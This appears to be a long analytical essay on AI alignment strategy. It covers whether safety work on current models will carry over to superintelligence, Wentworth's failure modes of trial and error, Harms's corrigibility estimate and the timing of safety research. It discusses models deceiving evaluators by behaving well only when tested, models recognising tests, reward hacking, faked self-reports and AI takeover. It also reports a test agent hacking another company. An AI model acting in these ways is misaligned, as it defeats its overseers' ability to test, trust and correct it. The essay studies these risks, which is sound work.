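A field may not recognize that its central problem has already been solved. Greenblatt pointed out that many people in deep learning didn't notice when theirs was, and that some may still not have. Another researcher compared interpretability today to GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 with a sample article about unicorns. It was unclear then whether writing such an article was a first step towards general intelligence or a passing amusement, and he thinks interpretability could equally become the method that works or a dead end.

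Researchers can look for early signs that the central problem is solved. If it is, separate groups' improvements should still help when combined and should keep working in larger systems, and researchers should be able to measure their progress. Capabilities research meets all three of these expectations fairly well. Safety researchers can check whether their techniques combine and whether they work on the next model, but nobody can yet test whether a technique aligns a superintelligence. Success on today's models is therefore some evidence for Greenblatt's view, but it can't rule out that a central problem remains.

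A mechanical engineer in the same discussion said that both descriptions fit his field. When a team develops a new surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out what the robot must do, because even the best design is useless if the requirements are wrong. In standardized work such as heating and ventilation, the requirements are well known and progress comes from many small improvements. He thought robotics looked like a collection of small advances, yet at any time one or two large problems had held it back. Gearboxes were once such a problem, and by 2025 the main ones were machine vision and batteries.

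A field can have a bottleneck at every moment and still advance over several decades through work on separate components. Robotics had time for batteries to improve, but AI safety might not have that long, so identifying the current bottleneck early matters more.

Wentworth and Greenblatt disagreed most about whether alignment will need a new paradigm, meaning a different approach that makes much of the earlier work irrelevant. Wentworth called it "extremely obvious" that alignment would need one before superintelligence. He could think of no current alignment technique that would plausibly work on AI far beyond human ability. Greenblatt thought AI systems might take over the research first. He guessed that careful use of current methods, with a lot of experimentation, could bring the risk from handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25 percent.

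Greenblatt also suggested that developers could deliberately keep using deep learning so that existing safety tools would still apply, even if some other kind of AI were more competitive. In terms of the parable, the friends could take the slower coast road to Los Angeles because they already have directions for part of it. Wentworth accepted that somebody could try this but thought it very unlikely to happen. It would probably require restraint from every leading developer, since a rival that switched to the more competitive kind could pull ahead with an AI that the existing tools didn't fit.

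### The streetlight objection

Even if useful subproblems exist, researchers may not choose them. Wentworth's December 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, accuses most alignment researchers of choosing problems because they are easy, like the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

He attributes this mainly to selection. He imagines two newcomers. One studies how to make an AI reveal what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy work. The other studies debate, a technique in which AIs argue opposing sides before a judge. He produces some modest results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. Anyone can see that he has produced something, though it is hard to measure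 whether his work reduces the danger. Over time the field fills up with people like him.

The same selection can operate on ideas. The head of an AI company who consults two safety experts has an obvious motive to adopt whichever view is easier to reconcile with building AI quickly. Wentworth also thinks many people who glimpse the hard part of a problem see no way to begin, "flinch away" within seconds, and then tell themselves that an easier version will be useful too. His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and give them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

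If Wentworth is right about selection, the number of researchers working on a problem is poor evidence of whether it matters. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could still be the right ones. One reviewer of the postmortem argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should consider how much progress they can make as well as how important a problem is. The reviewer also wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in MATS, a training program for alignment researchers.

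Another critic thought that the first newcomer in the story gave up too soon. Theoretical arguments can show that a technique won't work in the worst case, but the worst case may not come up in practice. For example, computer scientists know of no fast method that exactly solves every case of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), but they have fast methods for some restricted kinds of case. The critic pointed to experiments in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Researchers who took the theoretical objections as final would never have run those experiments.

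In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares had made a complaint similar to Wentworth's. The "hard bit" that concerned him was that an AI might suddenly become capable in many new areas without its alignment carrying over to them. He reviewed more than a dozen proposals and concluded that most either assumed this problem away or tried to go around it. He compared the field to pandemic planners who neglect the real disaster scenarios and focus on getting people to eat more healthily.

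However, Soares praised the people doing the other work, called for more interpretability research and endorsed efforts on other real problems. His objection was to how the field as a whole divided its effort. He considered the problem "normally hard" and predicted "death by problem not assailed." He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing about a hundred largely unrelated approaches to the hard problem, he would start to think the odds might be good, even though he doubted each approach.

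By his reasoning, if each approach has a 1 percent chance of success and the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With five approaches, it is about 5 percent. As with stacked safeguards, the chance would be lower if the approaches shared a weakness.

### Productive mistakes

The main historical reply to the demand for a complete solution is that science rarely begins with one. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay for the AI safety company Conjecture, Shimi (2022) wrote that he wouldn't bet on any existing alignment proposal but still thought the field was making progress. He argued that researchers usually reach a solution through many inadequate ideas, and later keep only a small part of most of them.

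His cases come from several sciences:

- In astronomy, Copernicus's theory that the planets circle the sun did not at first predict their positions as well as the older theory that put the earth at the center.
- In chemistry, researchers worked out the formulas of basic molecules by combining several approaches, each of which captured only part of the truth.
- Computer science grew out of a seemingly barren debate about the foundations of mathematics, and researchers in computational complexity have learned more by studying why some of their problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions.

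Shimi takes his title from a remark by Goro Shimura about his friend, the mathematician Yutaka Taniyama. Shimura admired Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction" and found it difficult to imitate. Andrew Wiles later used a conjecture named after the two men to prove Fermat's last theorem.

These cases show that an inadequate idea can contribute to a solution, but they don't show how often this happens. Shimi chose them knowing how they had turned out, and a history of abandoned theories would be less encouraging. Progress in these cases was also slow. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and Kepler's elliptical orbits, which made it much more accurate, followed in 1609. Shimi expected to have only 5 to 15 years and concluded that people should look for ways to speed up research.

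Shimi also doesn't defend all easy work. The alignment researchers he praises, including Wentworth, were mostly making bold attempts at fundamental questions. He wants many different kinds of attempt because each can reveal evidence that the others miss, which is close to what Soares wants.

A later essay defends working under the streetlight more directly. Its author points out that ChatGPT was a refined version of GPT-3, which was a larger GPT-2, which built on a series of smaller inventions. These modest steps together led to systems that seemed impossible in 2014. The author accepts that researchers are unlikely to stumble on a general alignment method in the same way before superintelligence arrives. But if the hard problem requires insights far beyond anyone's present reach, the author argues, researchers have to start with the problems they can solve, without knowing which will lead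 anywhere, and keep checking whether the hard problem has become tractable.

The history of ChatGPT only partly supports this. Developers could measure whether each new model was better than the last and drop the ideas that didn't help. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure for the hard problem, so they could make many small improvements that don't lead to a solution.

### Working on methods known to be insufficient

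Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research accepts much of the criticism and still defends the work. He believes that the alignment techniques proposed so far, even combined, would not reliably align a superintelligence that could compete with unaligned ones. One reason is that a very capable network may use concepts too complicated or alien for people to understand, even with the best possible interpretability tool.

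He nevertheless gives several reasons for working out the practical details of such techniques. People may only need to align systems slightly more capable than themselves. The techniques may also work better than theory suggests, if networks organize their concepts in convenient ways. And they may become part of a better method. Many alignment plans need a way to see what a model is doing, so interpretability could be useful to whoever finds the right plan. Shlegeris thinks RLHF doesn't solve alignment but teaches researchers things they need to know for more advanced methods in which AI systems help the human judges. Teams also learn to run large experiments and work together, skills that would remain useful even if the technique were dropped.

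He also explains how he could be wrong. Somebody might find an elegant method for the whole problem that solves all the subproblems automatically. The earlier work on them would then have been wasted, as a lot of older research in computer vision and language processing now seems to have been after deep learning.

Shlegeris wants researchers to be honest about these limits. He thinks they often switch between calling a technique useful research and saying it might align powerful AI, even when they could see in advance that it might have flaws that appear only in more powerful systems. If researchers forget that their methods are insufficient, they may stop looking for better ones. One reader suggested that people doing incremental work also ask whether it helps people come up with better approaches or only refines approaches they already know will fall short.

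Interpretability researchers are divided over a similar choice. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead, it would choose problems that seemed directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on smaller stand-in tasks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the attempt to understand networks fully is still making progress, and that such understanding makes it much easier to find out what is really going on in a model. One reader, commenting on the DeepMind piece, argued that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Both groups think they are working on what matters most, so telling researchers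 to concentrate on the bottleneck won't settle the dispute.

### Older tools in newer models

Some recent experiments indicate more directly whether safety work survives a change of model. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred interpretability tools between 11 language models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One tool chooses among several answers using a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Another judges whether a review is positive or negative. Researchers normally rebuild such tools for each model using labeled examples. The team instead gave pairs of models the same unlabeled text, worked out a simple mathematical translation between the models' internal activity, and used it to transfer each tool.

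The results depended heavily on the text used to build the translation. With ordinary questions, the transferred answer-choosing tool provided 77 percent of the benefit of the new model's own tool on a test of common misconceptions, but only 16 percent on school science questions. Adding text similar to what the tool would read raised these figures to 98 and 88 percent. The review tool reached about 90 percent accuracy, as good as one built for the new model. With a translation based only on mathematics problems, its accuracy was 57.5 percent, not far above chance.

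This is encouraging for people who want to build on earlier work, and the extra text needed no labels. But all 11 models work in broadly the same way, so the experiment supports Greenblatt's picture within the current paradigm and gives little evidence about what would survive a new one.

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried a somewhat larger change, applying sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, which start with blanked-out text and fill it in over many passes. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break down a model's internal activity into features people can recognize. Researchers developed them for language models that write one word after another.

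The researchers had to train new autoencoders and revise the existing procedure. They had to decide whether to train the autoencoders on the blanks or on the visible text, and how to adjust a feature repeatedly as the model filled in its answer. With these changes, the autoencoders found understandable features in two diffusion models. Adjusting the features often influenced the output more effectively than it did in comparable ordinary models.

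Other tools may not work as well when models change. If a model reasons in hidden states instead of words, people can't monitor it by reading its reasoning, though the tests in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) suggest that other methods can make up for this on some tasks.

Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, have lasted longer. Researchers introduced the simplest kind in 2016, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Earlier designs trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text can drown out a short harmful passage. The researchers designed probes that respond to the most suspicious part instead, and their findings helped Google DeepMind put probes into the public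 versions of Gemini. The new designs did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their requests.

The road-trip parable leaves out the immediate value of some safety work. Directions from Monterey are worthless to people who drive inland, but a probe that stops a cyberattack has prevented some harm even if probes never help align a superintelligence.

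## Whether trial and error on today's AI carries over to more powerful AI

Google DeepMind's researchers improved their probes through the iterative design loop. They tried a design, saw that it failed on long inputs and changed it. Supporters of the incremental approach expect this loop to work for AI as it has for other technologies, with developers learning from each model how to make the next one safer.

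*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes five ways trial and error can fail. The essay is the basis for Wentworth's claim that a little extra iteration will rarely decide whether humanity survives.

### Five ways the loop can break

One danger is that an AI could become far more powerful from one version to the next. Developers would then have to get the new version right on the first try, because they would never have worked with anything like it. Yudkowsky's example of such a jump is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played Go against itself for a day or so and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. Language models have improved more gradually, which is one reason some researchers have become more optimistic.

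A model may also deceive its developers by behaving well only because it expects them to test it, so they find no problem to fix.

Problems can disappear from view even if nobody means to deceive anyone. Wentworth imagines a software executive who tries to reduce errors in the company's product by paying programmers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard and docking their pay when more appear. The programmers may fix some bugs, but it is easier to stop the software from reporting them. The software then begins to fail silently, and customers have at least as much trouble as before. If the dashboard goes from 100 errors a day to zero, the executive can't tell whether the programmers fixed all 100 or fixed 70 and silenced 30.

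Wentworth thinks RLHF hides faults in the same way, because raters can mark down only the faults they notice. This can happen even if the model isn't clever, because people consistently overlook certain kinds of mistakes and training reinforces whatever they miss. Wentworth thinks a company building very advanced AI will quite likely see some problems in advance and train the model until those problems are hard to notice, without fixing their causes.

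One objection is that organizations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that humanity is hard to wipe out with twentieth-century abilities. People often learn of a hidden problem only after it has caused a disaster, which is too late if the disaster kills everyone.

Trial and error can also fail because developers don't know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, and people worldwide copy it. Nobody thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, so the model's answer didn't include the fact that it could. Repeated tests of the generator as a power source would not have revealed this danger.

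Asking an AI what to worry about helps only if people can check the answer. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder, which looks to the lord like a strange ritual with dung, coal and brimstone. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another tells him the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. He could try making the powder himself, but he would be mixing explosives by a method he doesn't understand, on the advice of an AI he may not be able to trust. People have a similar problem with human experts, because those who know little about a field often can't tell its good practitioners from its bad ones.

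Some problems take a long time to appear. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but among other harms, it also made people less intelligent and more aggressive. No short laboratory test could have shown this, and it became clear only after decades of widespread use. Wentworth suggests that AI might likewise damage people's judgment slowly, leaving them less able to deal with a later and more obvious danger.

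The last item on his list, which he takes from Christiano, is that trial and error gives people only what they can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and see which ones work. That method can't be used to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he reached the right conclusion. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime without reducing crime, by discouraging people from reporting it. Wentworth thinks this limit is the main reason the loop probably won't be enough for alignment. In most fields people have a good idea of what they want, but in alignment, working that out is a central part of the problem.

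Christiano himself is much less pessimistic, as one of Wentworth's critics pointed out. He expects that for a while people will notice when their measures go wrong and improve them. Leaded gasoline is also a partly encouraging example, since governments eventually banned it for cars, but that took most of a century, and the gasoline did enormous harm in the meantime. Whether AI developers can rely on such slow correction depends on how much time they have and whether they can undo the damage.

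### A limited number of attempts

One reader of Wentworth's essay suggested replacing the sudden jump with a more general danger, irreversible catastrophe. Trial and error presumably finds a solution eventually if there is one, but nobody can guarantee that it will do so before the point of no return, after which people can no longer correct an AI failure. In the most extreme sudden jump, people get no practice attempts. If AI advances slowly, they get more, but still a limited number. Wentworth agreed and said he had listed the versions that people most often use.

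If each attempt has a probability p of producing a solution, independently of the others, the probability of finding one within N attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Attempts before the point of no return | If each has a 5% chance | If each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 79% | 99.9% |

Safety work can therefore help by improving experiments and tools for finding faults, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and by slowing development, which allows more attempts. A sudden jump is very dangerous because it moves people to the top row, where even good methods often fail.

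The formula assumes that the problem stays the same, and the same reader warned that it won't. As AI becomes more capable, developers have to align systems that can do new things. Suppose a developer starts with 16 serious faults and each round of work removes half of them. After four rounds, one is left. But if every round also brings a more capable model with four new faults, the number falls from 16 to 12, then to 10 and 9, and levels off at about 8. With two rounds of repair for each new model, it would level off at about 5. Each round still removes half the faults, but new models arrive too quickly for the developer to clear them.

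Some people who expect gradual progress think there will be enough attempts. They argue that if no AI suddenly becomes far more powerful than the rest, control will pass from humans to AI systems little by little, and no single release will decide everything. Companies can release imperfect systems, watch them fail and correct the next version, as with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose faults developers could address in later models.

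However, Sydney's failures were easy to see and did little lasting harm. Gradual progress, like commercial pressure, helps less with faults that people overlook, and it doesn't guarantee that fixes will keep pace with new models.

### Getting the first critical attempt right

The first critical attempt is the first time people run an AI that could take over the world if it tried. Many people believe this attempt has to succeed, because nobody could try again after a failure. Even if they are right, people might still learn something useful beforehand.

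Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often switches between these two claims. He agrees that the first critical attempt must succeed, but thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. They already have simplified models of alignment failure to study, and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. In his view, the need to succeed on the first critical attempt makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder. It makes the institutional problem much harder, because nothing forces developers to solve alignment before they go ahead, and nobody can be sure which experiments resemble the real case.

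*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses an analogy that also allows for earlier learning. An inventor can build on predecessors' steam-powered water pumps and simpler machines, but will die if the new engine has a mistake in it. Nobody has yet heard of brakes or steering, and the inventor can learn a lot about steam from the pumps without learning that a vehicle needs a way to stop.

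Yudkowsky and Soares develop this argument on their book's website, in *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" covers AI too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" begins once a superintelligence, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align AI in the first period in a way that holds in the second. They can never thoroughly test the alignment under the conditions of the second period, because an AI that failed the test would kill them.

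They compare this to making a co-worker named Bob the dictator of a country. As a test, people might first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching, and that they could still beat him up or refuse him the job. So even if he behaved well, people would learn little about what he would do with an army. Karnofsky, who is much more hopeful about incremental work, illustrates the same difficulty with Shakespeare's King Lear, who gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him and discovers their contempt once they have power.

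Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would test only an AI weak enough to be fooled. An AI that has built a real weapon or escape route, and understands it in detail, is in a different situation from one that has only been told that it has one. Researchers could also try to read the AI's mind and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more intelligent, and nobody would have tested the theory on a superintelligence.

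*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that earlier experiments have some value. Engineers with reliable tools and strong theories have occasionally built space probes that worked the first time, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have neither. Their argument therefore leads towards the all-at-once approach, because if nobody can test the final system, people need to understand it well enough to do without the test.

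They use Newtonian mechanics to show how misleading a good record can be. Suppose that aliens offered humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but threatened to destroy humanity if the delivery failed. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws could point to successful predictions in a thousand areas. But those laws break down close to the speed of light, and the only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of that error, despite all the successful predictions.

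The example also shows that evidence from Before can reveal a problem. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it. And Newton's laws are accurate enough for most travel within the solar system, though not for travel near the speed of light. Similarly, how badly lessons from today's AI will mislead people depends on how different powerful AI is from today's systems.

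There may also be no single critical attempt. One commenter who broadly agreed with Christiano thought this quite likely, and expected imperfect tools for understanding and steering models to be especially useful in that case. Another pointed out that an AI with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more capable AIs to replace it. People could then learn from a real failure. But the same commenter thought an AI 95 percent sure of success would be in a very different position, so an earlier failure might not show how it would behave.

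Researchers can build models with particular faults to see whether their methods find them, or test whether restrictions can contain a model that is trying to get around them. This lets them use trial and error on problems that customers have never seen, without waiting for dangerous failures to happen by themselves. A method that keeps passing such tests might still fail on a superintelligence, but researchers would at least learn which methods fail before that point.

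### Harms's estimate

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), alignment researcher Max Harms tries to imagine trial and error working under very favorable conditions. He focuses on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He asks whether people could start with an AI that is roughly corrigible in familiar situations and improve it step by step until it is fully corrigible.

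The AI in his example, Yunna, runs as thousands of copies and resembles a team of a thousand fast, very intelligent people. Her developers can read her reasoning, limit the number of copies, set traps for her and examine her internal workings. They trained her to accept being switched off and to report other copies that propose scheming, although the training data contains mistakes. She answers to one wise and cautious person.

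Harms thinks trying to build a corrigible superintelligence this way would probably fail, and also calls it reckless. Wentworth is sure it would fail. Harms thinks Wentworth's five dangers are really three, and roughly estimates the chance of getting past each.

| Danger | What it covers on Wentworth's list | Chance of getting past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | Capability jumps | 75% |
| Deception | Deceptive models and hidden problems | 50% |
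| Confusion about the goal | Not knowing what to look for, and getting only what is measured | 30% |
| All three | | About 11% |

The last figure is the product of the other three (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.1125). Harms described this as thinking out loud, but said the result felt about right. Confusion worries him most because nobody has defined corrigibility exactly, so nobody can say precisely what Yunna should become. He mainly hopes that corrigibility is a simpler goal than the whole of human values. He also thinks a group of philosophers and researchers could check Yunna's ideas about corrigibility without being too easily manipulated, for instance if other systems paraphrased what she writes.

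As with stacked safeguards, multiplying the chances assumes that the three dangers are independent. They probably aren't, since a careful project would do better against all of them. Suppose the project is equally likely to be excellent or poor. An excellent project has chances of 95, 80 and 50 percent of overcoming the three dangers, and a poor one has chances of 55, 20 and 10 percent. The averages are still 75, 50 and 30 percent, but the overall chance of success is about 20 percent rather than 11.

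Reducing one danger could also increase another. Training Yunna to help with philosophical questions might reduce confusion about the goal, but Harms notes that it might also make her better at persuading people of mistaken ideas. Without any assumption about how the dangers are related, his three figures are compatible with an overall chance from 0 to 30 percent.

The estimate also depends on the number of dangers. If people have an even chance of surviving each danger, their chance of surviving all of them is 12.5 percent with three dangers and about 3 percent with five. Harms is therefore optimistic partly because he combines the items on the list, although counting the same danger twice would make the estimate too low.

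His figure applies only to a project like Yunna's, with unusually cautious developers, so it isn't an estimate of humanity's chance of survival. But judging by his numbers, effort would probably help most in getting past confusion. Raising the chance of doing so from 30 to 40 percent would increase the overall chance from 11 to 15 percent, while the same 10-point improvement against sudden change would increase it only to about 13 percent.

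### What good behavior reveals about a model

Wentworth objected mainly to one of Harms's reasons for hope, which was that Harms expected a roughly corrigible AI to search its own mind for schemes and report what it found. Wentworth replied that training can reward text that looks like the result of such a search but can't directly reward the search, and that faking the search could be easier than doing it. He added that people and today's models often settle on an answer and then invent a false account of how they reached it.

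Harms answered with the example of a student learning algebra. A student who solves one equation may have memorized the answer, cheated or read the teacher's face. The teacher can set harder problems, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles of algebra. Each test the student passes is evidence of understanding, though not proof.

Harms acknowledged that testing values is different from testing abilities, because a student who can do algebra may do it out of love for the subject or for a cookie. But he thought behavior could also be evidence of motives. If a beaver builds dams on top of a speaker that plays the sound of running water, it probably wants to stop the sound. Unlike the beaver, an AI might know it is being tested, so Harms would isolate small groups of copies of the AI and try to make them believe that nobody was watching.

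How much such a test reveals depends on how often a model that is only pretending to be corrigible would pass it. Suppose a model is equally likely to be corrigible or pretending, and a corrigible model passes 99 percent of the time. If a pretender passes half the time, one pass raises the probability that the model is corrigible from 50 to 66 percent. If a pretender passes 90 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 52 percent. Repeating the test helps if a pretender sometimes fails, but not if it can recognize every test of that kind.

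Wentworth's objection goes further than this calculation. He thinks that when people study something they can't observe by measuring something else, they usually misunderstand how the two are related. They don't know how often a pretender would pass, and may not even know whether passing is a good sign. He said that in practice the measurement is about as likely as not to change their minds in the wrong direction, so they should ignore it. Harms had asked whether other fields make progress despite similar problems, and Wentworth answered that they mostly don't. He thought that successful fields get around such problems, for instance by having enough customers who can recognize a bad product, and that people in other fields make little progress or only pretend to.

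Behavior still seems to provide some evidence, because researchers can check how a test relates to what they care about. For example, they can train one model to pretend and another not to, then see whether the test distinguishes them. They can also use interpretability to look for signs of deception inside a model, although the available checks are crude. If these methods improve, good behavior will become better evidence. But Wentworth's doubt remains for models much more capable than any that researchers have deliberately trained to pretend.

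### Evidence from recent systems

In 2020, OpenAI researchers used RLHF to train a model to summarize text, with a penalty that kept it close to its original behavior. As they reduced the penalty, human raters liked the summaries more at first, then less as the model over-optimized for the reward model's scores. The reward model had apparently learned to give high scores to triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp." Trial and error could address this fault because the researchers could see it and choose a stronger penalty. But they used human ratings as the final measure of quality, so the experiment couldn't reveal mistakes that the raters overlooked.

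Another OpenAI experiment got around this by using a weak AI in place of the human raters. The weak model produced the labels for training a stronger one, and people, who knew more than the weak model, could then check what the stronger one had learned. This imitates the future problem of supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors. It lets researchers learn something about After while still in Before, though a model trained this way has no real opportunity to take over.

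The experiments also become harder to interpret when models recognize them. METR (2026), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, raised this concern in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, it misbehaves in 5 percent of the tests it mistakes for real use. A lower rate of misbehavior after training could mean that the model has better motives or that it has become better at recognizing tests.

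A more serious failure surprised officials in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). People could still learn from it, and in August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

AI companies already rely on lessons from earlier models when they argue that new ones are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone undetected. One reason was the company's experience with previous models. Another was its experience with training processes it had deliberately designed to produce bad results, and it thought this experience made such misalignment "somewhat unlikely." Anthropic acknowledged several limitations that resemble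 Wentworth's list. A model's abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as it becomes larger, models might have hidden abilities, and they might notice tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

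The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, described a similar uncertainty in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are hard but within reach of its methods. He thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond those methods.

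The reason the risk was low matters a great deal for trial and error. If alignment training had been the main reason, the finding would be some evidence that the same training could help keep the next model safe. Limited capabilities give less protection as models improve. Anthropic could still assess each new model before relying on it, but its tests would have to detect any increase in danger, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that its methods would do so.

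## Working on safety now or leaving it for later

One reason to put off safety work until more powerful models exist is that lessons from today's models may not carry over to them. People who favor waiting can also argue that later researchers will know more, and that AI systems will soon do most of the research. Critics answer that some work takes years no matter how many researchers join in, and that there may be no quiet period at the end in which to do it.

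### Reasons to wait

The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). In his example, someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer might then discover that another risk mattered more, that she had studied an unimportant part of AI, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

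His warning looks sensible in hindsight. A researcher choosing a technical problem in 2014, years before GPT-2, would have needed some luck to pick one that still mattered for large language models.

Waiting also lets resources grow. Ord notes that money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labor after two or three decades. AI could have a much larger effect. If it made researchers ten times as productive, a team could do a year's work in five weeks. Someone who expects this soon may see little point in starting the work at today's pace.

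### Work that is worth more when it comes early

Ord thought people should do different kinds of work at different times, rather than simply wait. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, for instance by training too many specialists in one risk, it is better to find out early. Learning skills and making an organization less likely to collapse are also better done early, because the benefits last. Recruiting people early is often better still, since recruits can recruit others. Ord guessed that an hour spent recruiting early could produce a hundred extra hours of work later, although he warned that a movement that grows too fast might fall apart or lose sight of its values.

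He also mentioned "serial depth." Deep research may have stages that must follow one another, just as builders can't start the second story of a skyscraper until they have finished the first. He was least sure about this consideration, and the business examples he knew of suggested allowing a couple of years at most.

He therefore thought direct research on a specific risk should mostly wait, unless it helped with the other tasks. For example, some early research might show whether the risk was real, or make the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

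Ord's advice depended on how far off human-level AI seemed. In the survey he used, the median AI expert put a 50 percent chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median for a group of leading researchers was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, which is plenty of time to build up a field before starting specialist work. Someone who now expects such AI within a few years should draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning, because on that timeline the threat is close enough to see and a new recruit has little time to recruit anyone else.

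### Preparing for AI that arrives early

People in 2014 could not be sure they had 25 years. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that this uncertainty is a reason to do some direct research early, because only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives within 20 years, while later researchers can still prepare for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that.

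He assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. One more researcher-year is then worth ten times as much if the total is 100 researcher-years as it is if the total is 1,000. With S for AI that comes soon and L for AI that comes later, the relative value of working on the two cases is:

v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)]

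Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to that case, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
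| Total work, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so work on the early case came out about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues mostly thought that case much less likely. But the estimates varied so widely that everyone's lowest figures give a ratio of about 0.1 and the highest give about 150.

Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that any work done now makes the field permanently larger. Work on the later case was then about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to the early case. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the Center on Long-Term Risk modeled how quickly funders should spend their money and concluded that they should probably spend more now.

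Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in about 2035. He worried that people would avoid preparing for AI to arrive that early because they would seem to have wasted twenty years if it didn't. If human-level AI arrives within the next few years, the people who prepared despite that risk will have chosen well.

### Serial and parallel research time

In 2022, Soares developed the idea of serial depth into an argument about alignment. Some research is parallel, meaning that more people can finish it sooner, while other research is serial because each step depends on the one before.

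In a simplified example from Soares, aligning human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Five-year projects make up 900 of these, and 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four projects that take 25 years each, no matter how many people join. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Soares used the example to criticize alignment researchers whose work brings AI closer, since losing two years would be fatal even if all the five-year projects got done. Starting the 25-year projects two years late would be just as bad.

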